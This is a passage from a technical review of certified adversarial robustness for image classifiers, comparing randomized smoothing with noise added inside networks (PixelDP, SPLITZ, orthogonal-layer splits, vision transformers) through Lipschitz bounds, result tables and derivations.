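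They attribute the decline to the Lipschitz bound, which becomes harder to keep small and tight as the first part grows. This is probably only part of the explanation. If a later split only made every bound too large by the same factor, every radius would shrink in the same proportion, but the small radii shrink much more than the large ones. With the split after the third layer, 84.4% of images have a certified radius of at least 0.5. With the split after the first layer, about the same share reaches 1.26, which is two and a half times as far. At the other end of the table, 49.4% of images reach 2.0 with the later split and a similar share reaches 2.3 with the earlier one, a difference of only 15%.

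This pattern could come from a bound that is looser for some images than for others, or from a loss of accuracy caused by constraining more layers, which Zeng and colleagues observed even without noise. Distinguishing the two would require each network's accuracy under noise and its Lipschitz constants after training, and the table includes neither.

For their main experiments, Zhong and Tandon split every network after its first affine layer. In a ResNet110, the first part is therefore a single convolution followed by a clipped ReLU. On ImageNet, they also remove the batch normalization after this convolution to get a tighter bound. They cite differences between early and late layers as their motivation, but the first part contains none of those differences, and almost the entire network receives noise.

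### Vision transformers

In *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) had even less choice about where to split the network. They applied PixelDP to a small vision transformer that divides each 32 × 32 image into 64 patches of 4 × 4 pixels. A linear layer, the patch embedding, turns the 48 colour values of each patch into 192 numbers. Attention blocks then combine information from different patches.

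Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant only on bounded sets of inputs. Yan and colleagues argue that the known bounds for such sets depend on the architecture and do not directly give a bound from pixels to the output of an attention block. They therefore add the noise right after the patch embedding. Because the patches do not overlap, the embedding layer's Lipschitz constant equals the spectral norm of its 192 × 48 matrix. They rescale this matrix to a spectral norm of 1 after every training step, so a radius certified at the split point also holds for the image.

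They also tested adding the noise after the first attention block instead. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, accuracy stayed near that of a network without noise at every noise level, with both Gaussian and Laplace noise. They describe the noise as absorbed by training. Training can do this when nothing limits the first part's Lipschitz constant, so the high accuracy does not certify any robustness.

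#### A bound that was too conservative

Even after the patch embedding, the choice of bound made a great difference. PixelDP can use Laplace noise, whose usual guarantee measures changes by the sum of their absolute values instead of their Euclidean length. To calculate the sensitivity in this measure, Yan and colleagues first used a bound that PixelDP applies to convolutions. For each colour channel, it adds up the absolute values of all the weights applied to that channel, here 192 outputs × 16 positions = 3,072 weights. But each pixel in a patch embedding has only one position in one patch, so its value in a channel is multiplied by only 192 of those weights.

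Rescaling the layer until this bound equals 1 makes its output about 123 times smaller than rescaling its spectral norm to 1. A short calculation explains the size of the factor. If the weights are random with standard deviation τ, their average absolute value is τ√(2/π), so the sum of C weights is about Cτ√(2/π). The spectral norm of a random matrix with M rows and N columns is about τ(√M + √N). The ratio is therefore about

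C√(2/π) / (√M + √N),

which is 118 for C = 3,072, M = 192 and N = 48. For the first convolution of a ResNet-50 adapted to small images, the formula gives 35 and the measured value was 38. The weights do not stay random, and in one training run the ratio for the transformer fell from 137 to about 55, but it remained large.

At the lowest noise level, which they had chosen for a radius of 0.03, the transformer's signal was only about 4% as strong as the noise. Test accuracy collapsed under this bound and recovered when they rescaled by the spectral norm:

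| Dataset | No noise | Gaussian, spectral bound | Laplace, PixelDP bound | Laplace, spectral bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.92% | 84.81% | 28.87% | 85.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.79% | 56.18% | 7.51% | 59.92% |
| SVHN | 97.01% | 95.17% | 19.59% | 96.36% |

The SVHN result is what a classifier would score by always guessing the most common digit. The amount of noise cannot explain the collapse, since the Gaussian noise had the larger standard deviation. The ResNet-50, where the ratio was smaller, reached 85.26% on CIFAR-10 with Laplace noise and the same PixelDP bound.

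A further test on CIFAR-10 used the same noise and measure of change but replaced the conservative bound with the exact sensitivity, which counts only the 192 weights applied to each pixel. Accuracy rose from 28.87% to 70.83%. Much of the accuracy loss therefore came from using a valid but loose bound. A loose bound has a stronger effect here than in the margin certificate, where it reduces the radius but doesn't change the network, because here the bound determined how strongly training had to shrink the signal.

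#### What the repaired networks can certify

The spectral norm restored accuracy but did not fit the usual guarantee for Laplace noise. Converting a Euclidean length to a sum of absolute values can multiply it by the square root of the number of values, which is about 111 for the 12,288 values at the split point. Yan and colleagues avoid this factor with a guarantee that builds on earlier work in differential privacy. If the first part's output can move by at most S in Euclidean length, Laplace noise of scale b satisfies PixelDP's privacy condition with

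ε = S²/(2b²) + (S/b) · √(2 ln(1/δ)).

The proof uses the ratio of a noisy output's likelihood under one image to its likelihood under the other. The logarithm of this ratio is a sum of independent terms, one for each value. The sum's average is at most S²/(2b²), and a standard inequality for sums of bounded terms limits how far the sum can rise above that average, except with probability δ. Both limits depend on the shift only through its Euclidean length, so the number of values does not appear in the bound.

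At ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, this guarantee requires Laplace noise with a standard deviation about 1.47 times that of the Gaussian noise needed for the same radius. Yan and colleagues therefore recommend Gaussian noise when only Euclidean perturbations matter. Their repaired networks could be certified without retraining, but had been trained with less noise than the new guarantee requires for the intended radius. For networks intended for a radius of 0.1, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.03 was 64.3% on CIFAR-10, 46.6% on CIFAR-100 and 91.6% on SVHN.

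Yan and colleagues trained the same transformer on CIFAR-10 with ordinary input smoothing, using Gaussian noise of σ = 0.25, and compared it with a repaired Laplace network. Both classified about 81% of test images correctly under noise, but at a radius of 0.05 input smoothing certified 75.75% and the Laplace network 51.65%. Increasing the number of noisy copies per Laplace certificate from 300 to 1,000 raised the Laplace figure to 56.30%, which still left most of the gap.

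The comparison changes the certificate formula as well as the location and type of noise, so it cannot show that adding noise after the patch embedding is inherently worse. PixelDP's formula gives much smaller radii than Cohen and colleagues' formula, even for the same votes. The networks with Gaussian noise after the patch embedding could use Cohen and colleagues' formula directly, because their first part has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

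Yan and colleagues kept PixelDP's formula for these Gaussian networks and tried to improve the networks with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with all other training settings the same, this raised certified accuracy from 45.0% to 53.3% at a radius of 0.05 and from 32.7% to 43.4% at 0.10. At 0.20, certified accuracy was zero with or without adversarial training. With σ = 0.25 and 300 unanimous votes, Cohen and colleagues' formula could certify a radius of almost 0.6 at 95% confidence, so the zeros do not necessarily mean that the networks are unstable at 0.20.

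On SVHN, combining noise and adversarial training from the start again produced a network that always predicted the most common digit. Training with noise for 300 epochs (passes over the data) and then adding adversarial examples for another 150 avoided this. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.15 was then 33.5%, compared with 27.4% when the last 150 epochs used noise alone. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

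Attention layers need no Lipschitz bound if they come after the noise. For ImageNet, Yan and colleagues used PixelDP's autoencoder design with two pretrained classifiers, Inception-v3 and a larger model, the vision transformer ViT-Base. Switching between them required no new bound. At the Gaussian noise level for a radius of 0.1, accuracy fell by about four percentage points for both, from 77.8% to 73.7% for Inception-v3 and from 81.1% to 77.0% for ViT-Base.

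## What split networks achieved in experiments

The main experiments on split networks had different aims. Lecuyer and colleagues (2018) wanted to certify networks too large for earlier methods, Zeng and colleagues (2021) wanted to make certification faster, and Zhong and Tandon (2024) wanted larger certified radii.

### Certificates for large networks

Lecuyer and colleagues tested PixelDP on five image datasets. For handwritten digits, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they added Gaussian noise after the classifier's first convolution. The digit classifier had two convolutions and a dense layer, and the classifiers for the other three datasets were wide 28-layer ResNets. For ImageNet, they used the autoencoder design with Inception-v3. After every training step, a projection brought the Lipschitz constant of the layer before the noise back to 1, so the noise's standard deviation σ is also the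 effective noise level at the input.

They chose the noise for target radii of 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. By the noise formula, this means σ of about 0.08, 0.25, 0.76 and 2.5. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell as follows:

| Noise | Handwritten digits | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 96.3% | 95.5% | 78.6% | 77.5% |
| σ ≈ 0.08 | 99.1% | 96.1% | 93.3% | 73.4% | – |
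| σ ≈ 0.25 | 99.1% | 93.1% | 87.0% | 62.4% | 68.3% |
| σ ≈ 0.76 | 98.2% | 79.6% | 70.9% | 44.3% | 57.7% |
| σ ≈ 2.5 | 11% | 28.2% | 44.3% | 22.1% | 37.7% |

The cost of the noise depends heavily on the dataset. At σ ≈ 0.25, the digit classifier lost almost nothing and the CIFAR-100 classifier lost 16 percentage points. At σ ≈ 2.5, the digit classifier did no better than guessing. (For CIFAR-10 at this noise level, the paper's text gives 37.7% instead of 44.3%. Since 37.7% is the ImageNet value, the text is probably wrong.)

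On ImageNet, the network with σ ≈ 0.25 had a certified accuracy of 59% for perturbations shorter than 0.09. The network with σ ≈ 0.76 reached 40% at a radius of 0.2. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was about 60% at a radius of 0.1. Lecuyer and colleagues knew of no earlier certificates against Euclidean perturbations for a dataset as large as ImageNet. When they trained the networks without noise and added it only for prediction, certified accuracy was near zero.

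More noise helped at larger radii. On CIFAR-10, the network with σ ≈ 0.08 had the highest certified accuracy up to a radius of 0.03. Beyond that, the network with σ ≈ 0.25 did better, until the one with σ ≈ 0.76 overtook it above a radius of 0.14. Ordinary smoothing has the same trade-off. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2026) describes it as a fundamental limitation of using a single noise level for all inputs, and proposes varying the noise level from input to input.

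However, PixelDP's formula explains the change of order at 0.14 better than the networks do. Even if the top class has an average score of exactly 1 and all other classes have 0, PixelDP can give a certificate only when δ is less than 1/(1 + e^ε), and its noise formula holds only for ε up to 1. The largest possible radius is therefore 0.57σ, reached with ε = 1 and δ just under 0.27. For σ ≈ 0.25 this is about 0.14, so the network's certified accuracy was zero beyond that radius, however stable the network was.

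Cohen and colleagues' 2019 formula also applies to these networks and raises the limit from 0.57σ to about 3.8σ. In Zhong and Tandon's comparison of published results, PixelDP certifies 22% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.25, compared with 61% for ordinary smoothing, and 2% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 43%. On ImageNet at a radius of 1, PixelDP certifies 0% of images and ordinary smoothing certifies 37%. The networks and their training also differ, so the formula may not account for the whole gap.

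### Faster certification

PixelDP added little to training time. On CIFAR-10, a training step took at most 0.66 seconds, compared with 0.65 without the noise. Prediction became much slower because the network has to process many noisy copies of each image. One copy took 0.01 seconds, 100 took 0.13 seconds and 1,000 took 1.23 seconds. Lecuyer and colleagues found that a certificate typically needed about 300 copies, or 0.42 seconds, and that 25 were enough to identify the top class without a certificate.

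The larger radii of ordinary smoothing usually require 100,000 copies. Zeng and colleagues therefore moved the noise deeper into the network. On CIFAR-10 they compared a ResNet18 with noise on the image to versions whose first part consisted of orthogonal layers. The times below are averages over σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and the other columns give the change in average certified radius (ACR) relative to noise on the image:

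| Share of layers made orthogonal | Seconds per image | ACR, σ = 0.25 | ACR, σ = 0.5 | ACR, σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (noise on the image) | 12.3 | – | – | – |
| 1/18 | 12.9 | +1.3% | −0.4% | −1.9% |
| 5/18 | 10.0 | +0.6% | −0.5% | +1.5% |
| 9/18 | 7.9 | −5.9% | −5.5% | −1.5% |
| 13/18 | 5.9 | −18.0% | −14.0% | −9.8% |

Zeng and colleagues use the 9/18 version as their main result. They report that it cut the time from about 12 seconds to 8, with relative losses in ACR of 5.93%, 5.50% and 1.50%. Accuracy under noise fell from 80.8% to 77.6% at σ = 0.25 and from 68.2% to 66.7% at σ = 0.5, but rose from 49.4% to 50.7% at σ = 1.0.

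The 5/18 version looks like the better compromise, since it saved almost a fifth of the time with no clear loss in ACR. The 13/18 version halved the time but reduced ACR by up to 18%. Using a single orthogonal layer saved no time.

Certification was faster in the main CIFAR-10 experiment because each copy went through fewer layers. Zeng and colleagues had also expected to save time by adding noise to fewer values, but in this experiment they added it to more, because the output of the first part had 32,768 values and the image has 3,072.

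On ImageNet, they used a 34-layer wide ResNet and made its first two layers and the next seven residual blocks orthogonal. They measured the certified radius on one random image from each of the 1,000 classes:

| σ | Seconds, noise on image | Seconds, split | ACR, noise on image | ACR, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.8 | 47.9 | 0.654 | 0.532 |
| 0.5 | 87.7 | 48.1 | 1.166 | 1.063 |
| 1.0 | 87.9 | 46.9 | 2.123 | 1.854 |

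Certification took about half as long, and accuracy under noise fell by around four percentage points. The ACR fell by 18.7% at σ = 0.25, 8.8% at σ = 0.5 and 12.7% at σ = 1.0. (The paper gives the loss at σ = 0.25 as 14.07%, which does not match its own table.)

The ImageNet radii are hard to compare with those in other papers. With noise of σ = 1.0 on the image, the ordinary network of Zeng and colleagues was 69% accurate, while Cohen and colleagues reported 44%. The ACR of 2.123 is far above the 0.875 that Zhong and Tandon list for ordinary smoothing at this noise level. A difference in units could explain both gaps. If the noise was added after dividing the pixel values by a standard deviation of about 0.25, then σ = 1.0 would correspond to only 0.25 on the original scale, where Cohen and colleagues reported 67% accuracy. The comparison between Zeng and colleagues' two networks would still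 be fair, because both would use the same units.

SPLITZ adds its noise after the first convolution, so almost the whole network has to process every copy. On one Nvidia P100 graphics card, Zhong and Tandon measured these times:

| Dataset | Network | Seconds per training epoch | Noisy copies per certificate | Seconds per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | LeNet | 15.1 | 100,000 | 1.0 |
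| CIFAR-10 | ResNet110 | 59.5 | 100,000 | 50.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 4,810.5 | 10,000 | 83.1 |

At this speed, certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes almost six days, and training for 200 epochs on ImageNet takes eleven days. Cohen and colleagues reported that ordinary smoothing with 100,000 copies took 15 and 110 seconds per image. Those times come from different hardware, but there is no sign that SPLITZ is faster.

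### Larger certified radii

Zhong and Tandon trained SPLITZ with noise levels σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and also 0.75 on handwritten digits. They certified each network at the noise level used to train it. They tested on the full test sets for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and on 1,000 ImageNet images.

For each competing method, the SPLITZ paper copied the best published result at each radius over the corresponding noise levels, so the results listed for one method may come from several networks. SPLITZ's own results on digits also come from more than one network. They are 80.2% at a radius of 1.5 and 62.3% at 2.0, but the network that reached 62.3%, with σ = 0.75, had 79.0% at 1.5.

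Most of the competing methods are improved versions of ordinary smoothing. MACER adds a term to the training loss that rewards larger certified radii. SmoothMix trains on blends of images with adversarial versions of them. Boosting and DRT both use ensembles, groups of networks that classify together. A method from 2023 first cleans the noisy image with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, and then classifies the result. It is the only method in the tables below that uses extra training data. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was:

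| Radius | Ordinary smoothing | MACER | Boosting | DRT | Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned | SPLITZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61.0% | 71.0% | 70.6% | 70.4% | 79.3% | 71.3% |
| 0.5 | 43.0% | 59.0% | 60.4% | 60.2% | 65.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.75 | 32.0% | 46.0% | 52.4% | 50.5% | 48.7% | 53.4% |
| 1.0 | 22.0% | 38.0% | 38.8% | 39.8% | 35.5% | 43.2% |

On CIFAR-10, SPLITZ outperforms the other methods that use no extra data at every radius, though at a radius of 0.25 it leads MACER by just 0.3 percentage points. Zhong and Tandon write that it outperforms the state of the art at every radius, but the denoiser, which uses extra data, is 8 points ahead at 0.25 and 2.3 points ahead at 0.5. At 1.0, SPLITZ leads all the listed methods, by 3.4 points over DRT and 7.7 over the denoiser.

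With 10,000 test images, each percentage has a standard error of about half a point, so the choice of test images is unlikely to explain a 3.4-point lead. The paper gives one value for each entry, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

On ImageNet, the pattern is similar but the leads are smaller:

| Radius | Ordinary smoothing | Boosting | DRT | Diffusion denoiser | SPLITZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
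| 1.0 | 37.0% | 44.6% | 44.4% | 54.3% | 43.2% |
| 1.5 | 29.0% | 38.4% | 39.8% | 38.1% | 38.6% |
| 2.0 | 19.0% | 28.6% | 30.4% | 29.5% | 31.2% |
| 3.0 | 12.0% | 21.2% | 23.2% | 13.1% | 23.9% |

At a radius of 1.0, the denoiser is 11 points ahead of SPLITZ, and both ensemble methods are also slightly ahead. At 1.5, DRT leads. SPLITZ leads at 2.0 and 3.0, ahead of DRT by 0.8 and 0.7 points, or eight and seven images in 1,000. The difference between two methods tested on separate samples of this size has a standard error of about two points. On ImageNet, SPLITZ is therefore well ahead of ordinary smoothing at these radii and about level with DRT.

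The largest gains were on handwritten digits:

| Radius | Ordinary smoothing | SmoothMix | DRT | SPLITZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67.3% | 81.8% | 83.3% | 80.2% |
| 1.75 | 46.2% | 70.7% | 69.6% | 71.3% |
| 2.0 | 32.5% | 44.9% | 48.3% | 62.3% |
| 2.25 | 19.7% | 37.1% | 40.3% | 51.7% |
| 2.5 | 10.9% | 29.3% | 34.8% | 40.5% |

SPLITZ's accuracy is 3 points below DRT's at a radius of 1.5 but 14 points above it at 2.0. It also falls more steadily as the radius grows. Between 1.75 and 2.0, SPLITZ loses 9 points, while DRT loses 21 and SmoothMix almost 26.

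On all three datasets, SPLITZ does best relative to the other methods at large radii, where more noise also helps. If the first part's Lipschitz constant is near 0.5, the training target, σ = 1.0 amounts to an effective input noise of about 2.0, twice the strongest noise in the selected results for the other methods. Some of the lead may therefore come from the amount of noise rather than from where it is added.

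### Accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy is a lower limit on a classifier's accuracy under attack, and the actual accuracy can be much higher. Lecuyer and colleagues attacked their networks on 1,000 random test images with a strong optimization method by Carlini and Wagner. Such an attack relies on gradients, and random noise makes these unreliable, which can make a network look more robust than it is, so they averaged the gradients over 20 noisy copies at every step.

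On ImageNet, perturbations of length 0.5 reduced the undefended Inception-v3 to 11% accuracy, while the PixelDP network with σ ≈ 0.25 stayed above 60%. At length 1.5, the undefended network misclassified every image. The PixelDP networks classified about 30% correctly with σ ≈ 0.25 and over 39% with σ ≈ 0.76. These perturbations are far longer than any radius PixelDP could certify for the same networks.

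They also compared PixelDP with a well-known adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. Both were about 87% accurate without an attack, and they remained about equal under perturbations of Euclidean length up to 1.2. The adversarially trained network had learned to resist a different kind of attack, which can change every pixel but only up to a small fixed limit, and it did clearly better under that attack. With a limit of 0.01 per pixel value, it was 77% accurate and PixelDP was 69% accurate. With a limit of 0.06, its accuracy fell to 22% and PixelDP's to zero.

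On SVHN, a small network with an earlier certified defence had an accuracy of 17% under Euclidean perturbations of length 0.5, compared with 55% for PixelDP. The earlier defence, too, was designed for limits on the change to each pixel. With a limit of 0.03 per pixel value, its accuracy was 32.7%, compared with 22.8% for PixelDP. PixelDP also benefited from a much larger network, which the earlier defence could not yet support.

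A certificate can also help users decide which predictions to trust. On CIFAR-10, PixelDP certified a radius of 0.05 for over 60% of the images, and 93.9% of these predictions were correct. Under attacks up to length 1.1, the certified predictions were up to ten percentage points more accurate than those of the adversarially trained network. However, PixelDP could leave out difficult images, while the other network had to classify every image.

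Zhong and Tandon attacked SPLITZ and ordinary smoothing on CIFAR-10, both with σ = 1.0. FGSM takes a single step along the gradient, and PGD takes many small ones:

| Attack | Method | Length 0.5 | Length 1.0 | Length 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Ordinary smoothing | 46.86% | 38.79% | 25.54% |
| FGSM | SPLITZ | 59.96% | 54.69% | 46.77% |
| PGD | Ordinary smoothing | 33.35% | 23.63% | 10.18% |
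| PGD | SPLITZ | 50.53% | 39.05% | 27.03% |

Under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, ordinary smoothing had an accuracy of 7.72% at length 2.0, and SPLITZ had 23.15%. SPLITZ did better in all these tests, although the same σ again means different amounts of effective input noise for the two methods.

PGD perturbations of length 1.0 reduced SPLITZ's accuracy to 39.05%, which is below its certified accuracy of 43.2% at a radius of 1.0. Apart from rare certification failures, no attack can push a classifier's accuracy below its certified accuracy, so the two figures cannot come from the same classifier. The 43.2% may come from a network with a smaller σ, or the attack test may have used fewer noisy copies for each prediction.

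### Data other than images

Zhong and Tandon also tested SPLITZ on two tabular datasets. Adult Income has 32,561 people for training and 12,661 for testing, and the task is to predict from 14 features, such as age, education and occupation, whether each person earns more than $50,000 a year. Law School has 3,403 applicants for training and 1,459 for testing, and the task is to predict from seven features, including test scores and grades, whether each applicant will pass the bar exam.

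The SPLITZ paper compares its method with ordinary smoothing and with a network trained using the local Lipschitz bound of Huang and colleagues. SPLITZ had the best trade-off between accuracy and certified radius on both datasets. The paper presents these results only as curves.

A certified radius is harder to interpret here than for images. Pixels share a scale, but the Euclidean distance between two people depends on how much a change of occupation counts relative to a year of age. One method's larger radius is an advantage over another's only if both use the same scaling, and even then the radius may include changes that no applicant could make.

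### Publication and follow-up work

*IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* has accepted the SPLITZ paper. The detailed figures above come from the submitted manuscript, which links to the code in an anonymized repository. In the July 2025 version, Zhong and Tandon report the same main result, a certified accuracy of 43.2% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1.0, compared with 39.8% for the best earlier method.

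There appears to be no independent replication or extension of SPLITZ from 2025 or 2026, although work that does not name the method would be easy to miss. The results therefore rest on Zhong and Tandon's experiments alone. A useful replication would train each network several times and report the Lipschitz constant of its first part alongside the certified accuracy.

Zhong and Tandon suggest combining SPLITZ with adversarial training or with a diffusion denoiser placed directly after the noise. The denoiser could be harder to add than they imply, because existing denoisers for smoothing work on noisy images, while SPLITZ adds noise to the output of a convolution. A suitable denoiser would probably have to be trained on such outputs.

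PixelDP's successors include the 2026 study of vision transformers by Yan and colleagues. An earlier one, *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (Phan, Thai and colleagues, 2020), adds Laplace noise to both the image and a hidden layer of an autoencoder. Each source of noise gives its own guarantee, and the rules of differential privacy allow the two guarantees to be combined into one certificate.

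Phan and colleagues' method, unlike PixelDP, also protects the training data, by limiting what the trained weights can reveal about any single training example. They tested it on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and report better robustness than earlier networks trained with privacy protection.

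## Whether noise inside the network can do better than noise at the input

Zhong and Tandon start from measurements of single layers and conclude that smoothing the input directly may not be the best choice. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. The layers of a trained network have very different Lipschitz constants.
2. The early layers tend to be the stable ones.
3. Randomized smoothing works with any second part, however unstable it is.
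4. Noise after the early layers should therefore give larger certified radii than noise on the image.

Lipschitz constants differ between layers, although part of the difference depends on how the network is written down. The evidence that early layers are more stable is mixed. SPLITZ hardly depends on this being true, because its training loss makes the first layer stable anyway.

The smoothing guarantee holds whatever layers follow the noise. If the noise is added to the image, those layers are the whole network, including its unstable late layers, so the guarantee gives no reason to move the noise inside the network.

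The guarantee is valid for any classifier, but a stable classifier can make sampling more efficient. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, average graded scores between 0 and 1 instead of counting votes. If a score has Lipschitz constant K, its variance under noise of standard deviation σ is at most σ²K², and a smaller variance gives a tighter confidence bound. With 10,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001, the error bound is about 0.021 at the largest possible variance, 0.25, and about 0.006 at a variance of 0.01. Counting votes doesn't give this benefit, because the variance of a vote is p(1 − p) for every classifier with vote share p. The tighter bound for scores is a reason to stabilize the layers after the noise, while SPLITZ stabilizes the layer before it.

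Split networks and ordinary smoothing need to be compared at the same effective input noise, σ/L. Both then certify a radius of (σ/L)·Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the vote share, so splitting helps only if noise of level σ at the split point gives a higher p than noise of level σ/L on the image.

### Noise after a linear first part

Suppose the first part computes Wx + b and W has spectral norm L. A linear map has the same local constant at every input and for every γ, so the split network certifies (σ/L)·Φ⁻¹(p). Input smoothing can reproduce this certificate exactly:

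1. Add Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ/L to the image x.
2. Apply the first part. This gives Wx + b + Wε, and the noise Wε has covariance (σ²/L²)WWᵀ.
3. Add independent Gaussian noise η with covariance σ²I − (σ²/L²)WWᵀ.
4. Apply the second part.

The noise η exists because no eigenvalue of WWᵀ exceeds L², so its variance is never negative in any direction. Since ε and η are independent, their covariances add up at the split point:

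(σ²/L²)WWᵀ + σ²I − (σ²/L²)WWᵀ = σ²I.

The second part therefore receives the same input distribution as in the split network, Wx + b plus noise of standard deviation σ in every direction, so each class gets the same vote share in both networks.

Steps 2 to 4 form a base classifier for noisy images. This classifier is random because of η, but the smoothing guarantee also holds for random classifiers. For example, the theorem in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022) covers any deterministic or random function. Input smoothing at level σ/L therefore certifies a radius of (σ/L)·Φ⁻¹(p) for every image, the same as the split network.

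The result holds for any number of consecutive linear layers, including a convolution followed by batch normalization in a trained network. Adding noise just before the first activation function can therefore never achieve more than adding noise to the image could. SPLITZ adds noise after a clipped ReLU, so the result does not apply to it directly.

Input smoothing can also leave out η, which isn't necessary for the certificate. Suppose W multiplies two coordinates by 2 and 0.5, and σ = 1. Then L = 2 and the effective input noise is 0.5. Suppose also that the two classes differ only in the second coordinate and that the image is at distance 1 from a flat boundary between them. W shrinks this distance to 0.5 at the split point, so p = Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.69 and the certified radius is 0.5/2 = 0.25. With noise of 0.5 on the image and no η, p = Φ(2) ≈ 0.98 and the radius is 1, the full distance to the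 boundary.

Zeng and colleagues warn that this loss can occur when the singular values of the first part vary widely. Their orthogonal layers avoid it because all their singular values are 1, so η is zero for a square matrix.

### Direction-dependent noise

If W is invertible, noise Z at the split point has the same effect as noise W⁻¹Z on the image:

Wx + b + Z = W(x + W⁻¹Z) + b.

In a direction that W multiplies by s, this input noise has standard deviation σ/s. The noise is smallest in the direction that W multiplies by the largest factor, L, and the certified radius depends only on this smallest standard deviation, σ/L.

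A certificate in the shape of an ellipsoid can take account of the stronger noise in the other directions. Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, prove that under Gaussian noise with covariance Σ, the prediction cannot change for any perturbation δ with

√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) < Φ⁻¹(p).

(This is the version for a known p. Their general formula also uses the runner-up's share.) For noise at the split point, Σ⁻¹ is WᵀW/σ², so the condition becomes

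‖Wδ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

This follows from smoothing at the split point, because the perturbation moves the output there by exactly Wδ. Dividing σΦ⁻¹(p) by L gives the radius of the largest ball inside the ellipsoid. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) has the corresponding result for noise that varies between coordinates. The smallest noise level determines the certified radius, while the full certified region extends further in the other directions.

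In the two-coordinate example, the certified region is an ellipse. The table gives its reach along each coordinate, for an image at distance 1 from the class boundary:

| Classes differ in | Vote share, split | Certified radius, split | Reach of the ellipse | Certified radius, noise on the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate (multiplied by 2) | 0.98 | 1 | 1 and 4 | 1 |
| Second coordinate (multiplied by 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.25 and 1 | 1 |

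Eiras and colleagues call one certificate superior to another if its region contains the other's. By this definition, the ellipse is superior in the first row, and ordinary smoothing is superior in the second. Ellipsoids therefore help if training makes the first part of the network respond weakly to changes in directions that carry no information about the class.

They also compare regions by volume, using the geometric mean of an ellipsoid's half-widths in place of the radius. For the ellipses above, this gives 2 and 0.5. With thousands of pixel values, the measure can greatly exceed the certified radius. If W multiplies one of 3,072 directions by 1 and all others by 0.1, the geometric mean is almost ten times the radius. An adversary can still use the ellipsoid's one narrow direction, so certified accuracy at a given Euclidean distance doesn't improve.

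*ANCER* chooses the noise levels separately for each test image to maximize the certified volume. Even when Eiras and colleagues count only the largest ball inside each certified region, they report better certified accuracy than earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This is compatible with the result for linear layers, which concerns a single noise distribution used for all images. Eiras and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the noise for each image requires substantial resources. To save computation, they give each coordinate its own noise level but don't correlate the noise between coordinates, whereas noise added after a convolution corresponds to input noise that is correlated between pixels.

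### What clipping changes

The derivation for linear layers fails at step 2 when there is a clipped ReLU before the split point. Noise on the image is no longer Gaussian after passing through the clipped units, so in general no η completes the derivation. But this does not mean that the split network does better.

One example is a classifier with a single input x, where one class lies at x = 0 and the other at x = 1. The first part computes 4x − 1.5 and applies a ReLU clipped at 1, so its output is 0 up to x = 0.375, then rises with slope 4 until it reaches 1 at x = 0.625 and stays there. The second part compares its noisy input with 0.5 to choose the class.

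At x = 0 the first part outputs 0, which is 0.5 away from the threshold, so the radius at the split point is 0.5 (with exact vote shares). The radius for x depends on the Lipschitz bound:

- The global constant is 4, which gives a radius of 0.125.
- The bound used in SPLITZ is 0 as long as the unit cannot leave zero, that is, for γ up to 0.375. Beyond that it jumps to 4. The best choice is γ = 0.375, which gives a radius of 0.375.
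- The exact local constant is 4 − 1.5/γ for γ between 0.375 and 0.625. At γ = 0.5 it is 1, which gives a radius of 0.5.

The values at x = 1 are the same by symmetry. Ordinary smoothing with a threshold at x = 0.5 also certifies a radius of 0.5 for both points, at any noise level. Since the two points are 1 apart, no method can certify more for both. In this example, the split network therefore matches input noise only with the exact local constant, and does worse with the bound that SPLITZ computes.

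### A nonlinear first part that does better

Adding noise after other nonlinear first parts can work better than adding it at the input, especially in high dimensions. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) studies a class that occupies a bounded region around the origin. Under input noise, the largest certified radius at the origin shrinks as the number of dimensions grows, because noise vectors in many dimensions are long and push most of the noisy copies out of the region.

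A constructed example shows how a first part could avoid this problem. Each input has 3,072 values, as in a CIFAR-10 image. One class consists only of the origin, the other of all points at distance 1 from it. The first part computes the input's distance from the origin, a single number, and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The second part adds noise to this number and compares the result with 0.5. The certified radius is 0.5 for every point, apart from a small loss due to sampling. With σ = 0.2, p is 0.994, well below the highest value that 100,000 votes can establish.

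Noise of σ = 0.2 on the input itself has a length of about 11 and almost completely hides a difference of 1. The best a base classifier can do for both classes is to compare the length of the noisy input with a threshold. It is then right about 56% of the time, which gives a radius of about 0.03. Less noise helps, but 100,000 votes cannot certify more than 3.8σ. The best compromise, at a σ of about 0.04, gives a radius of only about 0.15. (With far weaker noise and an astronomical number of votes, input smoothing would also approach 0.5.)

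So the equivalence for linear first parts does not extend to nonlinear ones. However, the first part in this example does all the classification, and the margin certificate would give the same radius of 0.5 without any noise. The single clipped convolution in SPLITZ processes small patches and cannot compute the length of the whole image, so it is an open question how much of this advantage it can gain.

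### A noise level for each image

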